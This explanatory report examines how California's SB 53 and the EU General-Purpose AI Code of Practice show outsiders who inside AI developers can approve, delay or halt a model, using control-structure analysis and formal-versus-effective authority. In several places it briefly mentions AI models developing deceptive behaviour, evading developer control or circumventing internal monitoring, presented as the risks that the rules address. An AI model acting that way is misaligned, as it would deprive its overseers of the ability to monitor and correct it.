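# What California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice Reveal About Who Decides on Safety at AI Developers

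## Who decides on safety at an AI developer, and what outsiders could know before 2026

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models. Each decides for itself when to start and stop training a model and when to let customers use it. Because these models might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, many developers have published promises about how they will manage such dangers. Two sets of rules made in 2025 go further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report to the state and protect whistleblowers. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, of July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It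 asks signatories to allocate responsibility for severe risks inside the company.

Companies produce documents under both sets of rules. These documents may show outsiders who inside a company actually has the authority to approve, delay or stop a model, or they may contain only standard wording that any company could sign.

An AI developer may need to stop a model at several points. Training takes weeks or months, and someone must be able to halt it if tests along the way show a dangerous ability. Someone must decide whether to release the finished model to customers, and whether the company's own staff may use it before then. After release, someone must be able to withdraw it. The engineer who runs the training job, the head of the safety team, the product manager who promised a release date, the chief executive and the board may each have some say.

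Regulators want to know who makes the final decision on safety because a rule has to be addressed to someone, and an inspector who finds a skipped test has to ask somebody why. An insurer has to estimate how likely a developer is to release a model against its own experts' advice, which depends on whether those experts can refuse. The public bears much of the harm if the decision is wrong but has no part in making it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' voluntary frameworks, adds two more interested groups: investors, and firms that build products on other companies' models and may inherit the liability.

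### The control structure

Safety engineers have a method for questions of this kind called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has roots in industries such as aviation and energy. STPA treats an accident as a failure of the controls that should have kept a system within safe limits. The analyst draws a control structure, a map of who controls what. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the map has at least five kinds of element: controllers, the actions open to them, the feedback they receive, other inputs and outputs, and the processes under control. Commands run down the map and feedback runs up, so a body's height shows its authority. Every controller acts on an internal picture of the process, and a wrong picture can lead to a wrong command, as when a pilot believes that a climbing aircraft is descending.

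Drawing the map can be enough to reveal a fault, typically a controller who must choose an action without the necessary feedback, or feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. The handbook also warns that a control structure "does not assume obedience", so an arrow means only that a channel for orders exists.

An outsider can map who decides on safety from a company's published documents by listing every body named, noting what each can do (recommend, approve, reverse), and tracing who reports to whom. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Under further clauses, which Stelling and colleagues quote, staff compile a report on the model's capabilities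 and another on its safeguards for the advisory group, the board may reverse a decision, and leadership can decide without the group's participation.

The advisory group receives the fullest feedback but cannot block a launch. The board can, but its committee is only "given visibility into processes" and may ask for reports. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee learns of a doubtful launch before or after it happens.

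A Dutch case gives some idea of how much can be reconstructed from public records. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) began with a city's public register of algorithms and its entry on Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. They drew a first map and had city staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups annotate it. The register showed that caseworkers had the final say and that the city had carried out two impact assessments, each entered simply as "Yes". City staff added the aldermen, who approve or reject such a system before it goes into use. A legal adviser pointed out that the register could not convey the conditions under which caseworkers decided, such as whether they were short of time or had to justify in writing any departure from the program's recommendation. Internal papers,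 which the city let the researchers read, showed that nobody tracked the program's error rates.

This evidence covers one tool in one city, with eight participants. But the city cooperated and was subject to a freedom of information law that does not apply to private companies, so the gap between map and practice is probably wider at an AI developer.

### Formal and effective authority

Avola's caseworkers had the right to decide, but the program may often have determined the outcome. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. "Effective authority" is a plainer name for the power a person or body holds in practice.

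Suppose a hypothetical company's charter requires a Safety Committee to approve every release. On Monday the chief executive publicly announces that a new model will go on sale on Friday, and customers begin placing orders. On Wednesday the committee reads a summary of the tests and approves the release. The minutes are accurate, and the committee has the right to refuse. But refusing would force the chief executive, who appoints its members, to back down publicly. The chief executive therefore has effective authority over the launch, even though the committee has formal authority.

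A subordinate can also have effective authority over decisions that formally belong to a superior. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior may always overrule the subordinate, but learning about the available projects takes effort. She learns which project is best with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she approves what he proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse. His choice therefore goes through with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.25 and *e* is 0.8, the superior chooses in 25 per cent of cases and the subordinate in 60 per cent, although only she has the right to decide. In the remaining 15 per cent, neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

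Her expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*), where *B* is the value to her of her best project, *g* is the cost of informing herself, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the subordinate's favourite project also serves her. Rubber-stamping is rational whenever α is above zero, but she loses most by it when α is small, as it might be if the team that wants to launch a model also writes the summary of its risks. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift decisions towards subordinates, and a chief executive with an imminent launch may well face both.

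This is a problem for anyone working from published documents, because an organisation chart shows who the superior is but not *E*, *e* or α. An outsider would need to know what evidence reached the person who signed, and when. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a paper on research teams that mix people and AI systems, sets a condition that seems to apply here too: human approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. The committee in the invented company fails this condition because it could not genuinely override, and a chief executive who signs unread reports fails it because the evidence was not inspected.

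### What outsiders had to go on

Before 2026 an outsider could draw on four main kinds of source: voluntary frameworks, companies' blog posts and self-reports, leaks, and litigation.

The frameworks grew out of public pledges. Developers made commitments at the White House in July 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 a group of them promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, twelve had published frameworks, while six others, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had promised to but had not. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul commitments as "voluntary pledges by self-selected participants". No US federal rule backed them after January 2025, when Executive Order 14179 revoked the previous administration's safety requirements.

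The frameworks differed a good deal on who decides. Anthropic's May 2025 version gave the final decision to the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Microsoft delegated risk management to designated senior executives. Stelling and colleagues judged that ten of the twelve companies described their protocols for go or no-go decisions at least moderately well. However, eight scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven provided almost no information on any body that could push back against management. Readers could often learn how a company made its decisions, but much less often whether anyone involved could refuse the chief executive.

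Developers' blog posts and self-reports mostly repeated their frameworks. The first, "Beta" version of OpenAI's framework set up an advisory group to help both leadership and the board. In February 2025, the company's update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025) described a group that makes recommendations to leadership. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that accompanied the April revision, leadership likewise receives the group's guidance and makes the final decision. The agreement between these texts adds little evidence, since OpenAI wrote all of them.

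Leaks and lawsuits can reveal information at times the company does not choose, but the information is incomplete. Leakers pass on what they saw, court files contain what bears on the claim, and the parties may settle before much of the file becomes public. Employees may also have signed agreements not to criticise the company. Stelling and colleagues found that, of the twelve frameworks, only Anthropic's included a promise not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

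In all these sources, the company chose what to disclose, or at least what to put in writing, and it could later change that choice. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, while version 3.0 referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues note that a change in public wording need not mean a change in internal practice. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's practices are stronger or weaker than its documents suggest.

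California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and found "systemic opacity in key areas", including safety practices and pre-deployment testing. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with published information, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection, but did not endorse any particular bill.

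### Five questions for an authority statement

An authority statement is a sentence that sets out who may take which decision, what triggers that decision, and who may overrule it. The five questions used here to help judge such statements were written for this reference and have no standing in California's or the EU's rules.

1. Who holds the decision? An office or a committee counts as an answer. "Leadership" is barely one.
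2. What may the holder decide? To approve, delay or halt is a power, and to consider or advise is not.
3. What triggers the decision?
4. Who can overrule it, and how?
5. What record remains?

A developer's description of who decides on safety can be vague or specific, as two invented examples show. The vague one is: "Senior leaders weigh safety carefully, with input from relevant experts, before any significant release." The specific one is: "If a model exceeds our biological-risk threshold, the Chief Safety Officer must block its release until an outside laboratory has passed the safeguards. Only the board, by majority vote, may lift the block, and the company secretary files the vote and the reasons within five days."

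| Question | Vague sentence | Specific sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | "Senior leaders", with no office or body | The Chief Safety Officer |
| What decision? | None; leaders "weigh" safety | Blocking a release |
| What trigger? | A "significant" release, undefined | A model above the threshold |
| Who can overrule? | No answer | The board, by majority vote |
| What record? | No answer | The vote and reasons, on file within five days |

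Full marks are evidence only of formal authority. The Chief Safety Officer may depend for test results on the very team that wants the launch, and the sentence covers release but not training. The record matters most here because outsiders are most likely to find signs that approval was a formality in a dated file of what the decision-maker saw, provided they can read it.

The phrase "appropriate governance function" is boilerplate, meaning wording so general or so widely shared that it would be equally true of another company. It fits any AI developer and most banks. A reader can test for boilerplate by replacing the company's name with a competitor's and checking whether anything becomes false. Boilerplate may be sincere, but it doesn't help a reader tell one company's arrangements from another's. OpenAI's clauses of April 2025 are more informative because they describe a particular advisory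 group, thresholds that trigger its review, and a board that can reverse decisions, though they don't specify who counts as "leadership".

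## What California's SB 53 requires developers to publish

SB 53 gives no California agency the power to approve or block a model, and it lets each developer choose who inside the company holds that power. The largest developers must publish certain documents and keep the commitments they make in them. Outsiders can therefore learn who decides only to the extent that the law requires those documents to include such detail. The Legislature reduced the required detail less than a month before the governor signed the bill.

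### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its more demanding predecessor, SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a September hearing, SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill targeted models by cost and size, whatever their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security".

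The working group that Newsom then convened produced the California Report, which took a "trust but verify" approach. In passages that the committee's analysis quotes, Bommasani and colleagues recalled how the tobacco industry hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, and argued that AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models. They wanted transparency about safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough, because these clarify "how developers justify decisions around model safety". They also pointed out that a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

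Until the report came out, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener's office then changed the bill to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the resulting law the first by a state to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

### Who the law covers

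The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text as signed, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is covered because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model intending to use that much computing power, even if it has not finished one.

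SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The whole group's revenue therefore counts for a laboratory owned by a larger company. An independent company whose annual revenue first exceeds the threshold in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2027.

Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. Other frontier developers must publish a short report at each release and report serious incidents, but a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a very capable model without publishing anything about who decides on its release. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to this. They quoted the California Report's warning against thresholds based on company size, which gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example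 of a small developer with influential models. At the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener answered that he did not want to burden start-ups as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the Legislature can change them.

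The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Wiener told the hearing that a model that encouraged children to kill themselves "may or may not fall into the definitions", and it is hard to see how a single death could. A company might have a powerful committee on child safety or election interference and leave it out of its framework.

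### The ten topics of the framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, here in shortened form:

1. Incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
2. Defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments.
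4. Reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations.
6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering.
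8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Instituting internal governance practices to ensure that the company carries out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The verb "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. On that reading, a developer could meet the requirement on third parties by writing that it uses outside evaluators when it thinks they would help.

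The topic on internal governance is the part of the law closest to the question of who decides, but its purpose is implementation. A compliance team that checks each quarter whether staff ran the required tests counts as an internal governance practice, and a developer could describe that team at length without identifying anyone who can refuse a release. The topic does not mention a board, a responsible officer, or any separation between the people who assess a risk and the people who want to launch.

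The topic on reviewing assessments comes closer to an actual decision, because it makes a review of the evidence part of deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. However, a developer can describe the review without saying who decides or what finding would lead to a refusal. SB 53 does not define "extensively." Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, so a developer can give an early version to an outside testing partner before the review is due.

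The framework must cover internal use as a separate topic because a model may cause harm before any customer sees it. Bommasani and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviour and circumvent oversight, and noted that other high-risk technologies commonly have policies on internal deployment. If a company uses a model only internally, the framework may be the only document the public ever sees, because the company sends summaries of its risk assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES).

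None of the ten topics expressly covers the decision to start or halt a training run, or who can make it. A developer may choose to include this under thresholds or mitigations.

### A thin paragraph and a rich one

A developer might write as little as this invented paragraph on governance, deployment and internal use: "Before deploying a frontier model or using one extensively inside the company, we review our risk assessments and whether our mitigations are adequate. Senior personnel oversee internal governance practices to ensure that we carry out this framework. We also assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents our oversight."

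A hypothetical developer could cover the same topics informatively by writing: "No frontier model may go to customers, or to more than 100 of our staff, until the Release Committee has voted. Its members are the chief scientist, the general counsel and the head of risk evaluation, and each receives the complete test reports five working days before the vote. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the head of risk evaluation can refuse release alone. The chief executive can reverse a refusal only with the written consent of the board's safety committee. The head of security can cut off internal access if a model evades monitoring, and only the Release Committee can restore it. The general counsel keeps the papers, votes and reasons for five years, and each transparency report includes the result of the vote."

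| Question | Thin paragraph | Rich paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | "Senior personnel" | The Release Committee; the head of security for internal access |
| What decision? | None; they "oversee" practices | Approving or refusing release and wide internal use; cutting off internal access |
| What trigger? | Deployment or extensive internal use, in the statute's own words | Release to customers, use by more than 100 staff, a crossed threshold, evaded monitoring |
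| Who can overrule? | No answer | The chief executive with the safety committee's consent; the Release Committee on internal access |
| What record? | No answer | Papers, votes and reasons for five years; the result in each transparency report |

The thin paragraph is boilerplate, since nearly all of it paraphrases the statute and another company could publish it under its own name. It is less clear whether it would satisfy the law. A regulator could argue that it falls short, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a promise to review things is barely a protocol. The Legislature also found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and instructed courts to read the act liberally. The developer could reply that the act requires it to describe an approach, which it has done, and that the Legislature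 considered stricter wording and dropped it. The developer's argument seems stronger on the level of detail, though a framework that was thin on all ten topics would be harder to defend than one thin paragraph.

Another reason a lawyer would probably prefer the thin version is that a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. This gives cautious developers a reason to be vague, because the company could break any specific commitment in the rich paragraph. If the test reports arrive three days before the vote instead of five, the company has departed from its framework. It is difficult to imagine what would breach "senior personnel oversee internal governance practices".

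The same penalty makes specific wording more credible when a developer does use it. Before 2026, a company could name a committee in a voluntary framework and ignore it at little legal risk. A precise statement of who has authority therefore deserves more weight in an SB 53 framework than in an earlier document, although it still describes only formal authority.

### The report due at each release

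A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took to fulfil the framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the long technical document that many already publish with a model.

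A developer can fill in every item in the report without stating who approved the release, though the requirement to summarise "other steps" taken to fulfil its framework could still reveal something about authority. If the framework requires a committee to vote before each release, the report should summarise that vote. If the framework only mentions senior oversight, there is no particular step to summarise, and the reports on every later model can be just as general.

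Developers may publish the report on the day of release, so they can explain a decision without giving outsiders a chance to question it beforehand.

### Changes, redactions and false statements

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is an improvement on the voluntary period, when Google DeepMind could remove its three named councils from its framework without having to explain why.

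The rule still has gaps. The act does not define "material", so a developer might argue that renaming or merging committees is a matter of internal organisation. The public may also learn of a change only after it has had its effect. A company could remove its safety committee's veto on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. It would meet the 30-day deadline, but anyone who read the framework on release day would have seen a veto that no longer existed. The company might have broken the version still on its website, but the act has no express rule on which version binds it in the meantime. Developers also do not have to keep old versions online, so readers can compare them only if they saved copies.

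Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The trade associations complained that not requiring confidential information at all would be better than making companies justify removing it. The rule may matter little for questions of authority, because a company that prefers not to disclose who can overrule its safety team has nothing to redact if it never writes that fact into the framework, and readers would see no redaction to ask about.

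The ban on false statements covers more than the required documents and, as written, includes blog posts and interviews. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

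The ban is strongest against specific claims. If a company wrote that its head of risk evaluation could refuse a release alone, but the chief executive overrode refusals at will, the statement would be false. The case is harder for the invented company whose Safety Committee approved a launch two days after the chief executive had announced it, because "The Safety Committee approves every release" is literally true. A prosecutor could call the statement misleading because the committee had no real chance to refuse, but would need evidence of what happened that week, which the published documents would not supply.

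### What the late amendments removed

Legislators chose to make the final text general. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the bill's successive versions, shows the changes the Assembly made on 5 September 2025. Earlier that summer, the bill had also lost a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. The table compares the provisions that bear most directly on who decides on safety.

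| Matter | Earlier versions, summer 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Detail of the framework | Describes each topic "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Decision to deploy | Published reasons, process and limits of the assessments | No equivalent |
| Internal governance | No separate topic | A topic on governance practices, and one on review before deployment or extensive internal use |
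| Shutdown | Whether the developer can promptly shut down copies it controls | Response to critical safety incidents, in general |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, independence and any constraints on them | The extent of their involvement |
| Internal-use assessments | Published | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |

The most important deletion here is the requirement to give an account of each decision to deploy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, describes a version that required this account only where deployment would pose a catastrophic risk. A later version extended the requirement to deployments generally, though a developer could reuse an earlier answer if its reasons had not materially changed. The September amendments removed the requirement and added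 the topic on internal governance. Developers must therefore publish a general description of how they say they govern themselves, but not an account of how they reached a particular decision. With both, readers could have compared the procedure promised with the procedure followed. Contradictions between two accounts can be informative even when the same company wrote them.

Losing the audits weakened the "verify" half of the California Report's formula. The September analysis acknowledged that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Checking a developer's claims now depends mainly on the attorney general, OES and employees who come forward.

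Wiener told the September hearing that the disclosures had been "streamlined and simplified" after talks with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, defended the result as the first law to hold companies to safety promises they had already made. Anthropic also supported the bill and praised its use of disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, but the minimum seems modest, since Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

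The trade associations remained opposed unless the Legislature amended the bill again. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations and called a million-dollar fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. Their letter also thanked Wiener for changing "the level of detail required" of the framework, which suggests that the companies' representatives thought the September wording really did require less detail. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener had described another difference from his vetoed bill as "No liability", meaning that developers would not be liable under the act for harm their models cause.

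The committee passed the amended bill 12 to 1. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly approved it 59 to 7 on 12 September, the Senate approved it 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still listed "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the design choices California faced at the start of implementation. The law gives no agency the power to write rules on that point. The attorney general could sue over a framework with too little detail, and the Legislature could restore the words it took out.

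## What the EU Code of Practice requires about responsibility for risk

SB 53 lets a developer describe its internal governance in almost any terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more specific, separating four kinds of responsibility for risk and suggesting which levels of a company should hold each. However, signatories send most of what they write under the Code to the European Commission's AI Office, and a company can assign all four responsibilities without giving anyone the right to refuse a release.

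### A voluntary code attached to binding duties

The AI Act binds providers of general-purpose AI models whether or not they sign the Code. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. According to Legal 500's briefing *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine their providers from 2 August 2026.

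Article 55 does not specify who inside a company must do this work. Independent experts appointed by the Commission added that detail when they drafted the Safety and Security chapter. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues cite Article 55 as the legal basis for a commitment on allocating responsibility, presumably because a company is unlikely to manage a risk well if nobody is responsible for it.

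The EU rules can apply to smaller developers than California's. The act presumes a model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. The experts nevertheless assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to act.

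Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover manipulation of this kind. OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from the critical risks in its own framework, but as a signatory it must assess that risk and make someone responsible for it.

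Commentators disagree about how much legal protection a signatory gets. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, both describe a presumption of conformity, meaning that the Commission would have to treat a signatory as compliant until it had reason to think otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) rejects this. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but Article 40 reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal. The Code's objectives support the narrower reading because they state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore allocate every responsibility as the Code suggests and still breach Article 55 if the arrangement failed in practice.

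The Code is also unlikely to become compulsory in its present form. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*, the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 and removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" across the EU.

Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that they get a seat on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, which coordinates on guidance and first met in January 2026.

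The Code still has some influence on companies that do not sign it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories' alternative approaches. The AI Office could reasonably ask a non-signatory who is responsible for risk, although the company need not use the Code's four categories to answer.

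### Who has signed

The Commission's September 2026 list of signatories contained 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The AI developer xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The list was longer in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign.

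The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies have allocated responsibility for systemic risk, because the commitment applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and many signatories are smaller firms that may never build one.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, and it was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026. In summer 2026 it accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-made content, as De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code of Practice as of January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 55 still binds any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

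### Four kinds of responsibility

The commitment on allocating responsibility, Commitment 8, has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, signatories must clearly define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The responsibilities include at least these four:

1. Oversight: overseeing the company's processes for assessing and mitigating risk.
2. Ownership: managing the risks and those processes, and managing the response to serious incidents.
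3. Support and monitoring: supporting the processes and checking how they work.
4. Assurance: advising the board, or another suitable independent body, on whether the processes are adequate.

Signatories divide these responsibilities among up to five levels: the board or another independent body, executive management, operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. The last two are included only "if available", and signatories may adapt the allocation to their structure and complexity.

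The Code calls the top of the company the "management body", which has an executive function (setting strategy and running the business) and a supervisory function (overseeing executive decisions). Depending on national law, different members of one board or separate bodies perform these functions. The definition fits companies in different countries, but it does not require the supervisors to come from outside the company.

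Measure 8.1 also describes an arrangement that fulfils it, if the arrangement suits the company's risks. A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees the process. The executives whose work may create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for managing it and assign narrower duties to their managers. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not run research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, provides assurance. Small and medium-sized companies may use simpler versions, such as giving oversight mainly to one board member.

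An invented company with 900 staff might allocate the responsibilities as follows.

| Responsibility | Level | Who holds it | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board | Risk Committee of three directors | Quarterly reports and a budget for outside advice |
| Ownership | Executives and operational teams | Head of Research and Head of Product; under them, the managers of each model | Staff and money to build safeguards |
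| Support and monitoring | Executives | Chief Risk Officer, with no research or product duties | 30 staff, and computing power for the tests they run |
| Assurance | Internal and external audit | Head of Internal Audit, with an outside auditor every year | Access to test records and minutes |

The Code makes the people who build a model answerable for its risks because they know it best and can change it fastest. They also want to launch it, so someone with no stake in the launch carries out the risk assessments. A chief risk officer is more likely than a head of product to report a problem that would delay a launch.

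But the allocation doesn't fully show who has authority. The table leaves out the invented company's chief executive, and the company could still satisfy Measure 8.1, because the Code requires only "suitable members" of executive management to own the risk. The table also doesn't show who appoints the Chief Risk Officer, sets her pay or can dismiss her. If the chief executive holds all three powers, the Chief Risk Officer may have little independence from research and product.

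In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the Code's commitment on responsibility for risk. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here", draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. The checklist could make later allocations easier to compare, but companies had already had to write their frameworks without it.

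### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires a signatory to ensure that its management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for risk. These resources are staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. They must be appropriate to the risks, but the Code sets no minimum amounts.

Access to information probably matters most for effective authority, because a board committee that receives only a two-page summary mostly has to trust whoever wrote it. The need for computing power is less obvious, but testing a large model thoroughly can take a lot of it, and a safety team that must ask the research department for computer time depends on the people it monitors. In the invented company, reserving a share of the computers for the Chief Risk Officer would make her more independent than giving her a more senior title would.

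Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", so that people with responsibilities take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk. The Code lists examples of what this looks like:

- Leaders explain the framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and assessors have enough independence to be unbiased.
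- In anonymous surveys, staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.

The remaining examples concern whistleblower policies and retaliation.

These are signs of effective authority. If 80 per cent of a safety team said in an anonymous survey that they could challenge a launch, and only 30 per cent said so the next year, the drop would reveal more than a new committee. But the Code gives these indicators only as examples. It does not require signatories to run the survey, and outsiders are unlikely to see the results if one does.

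### What the framework must record

Four of the required contents of a signatory's Safety and Security Framework bear on who decides:

- how the company allocates responsibility under Commitment 8
- the criteria by which it determines whether a risk is acceptable
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed with a model, and by what process
- how the company updates the framework and determines that an update is "confirmed", which means that it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require

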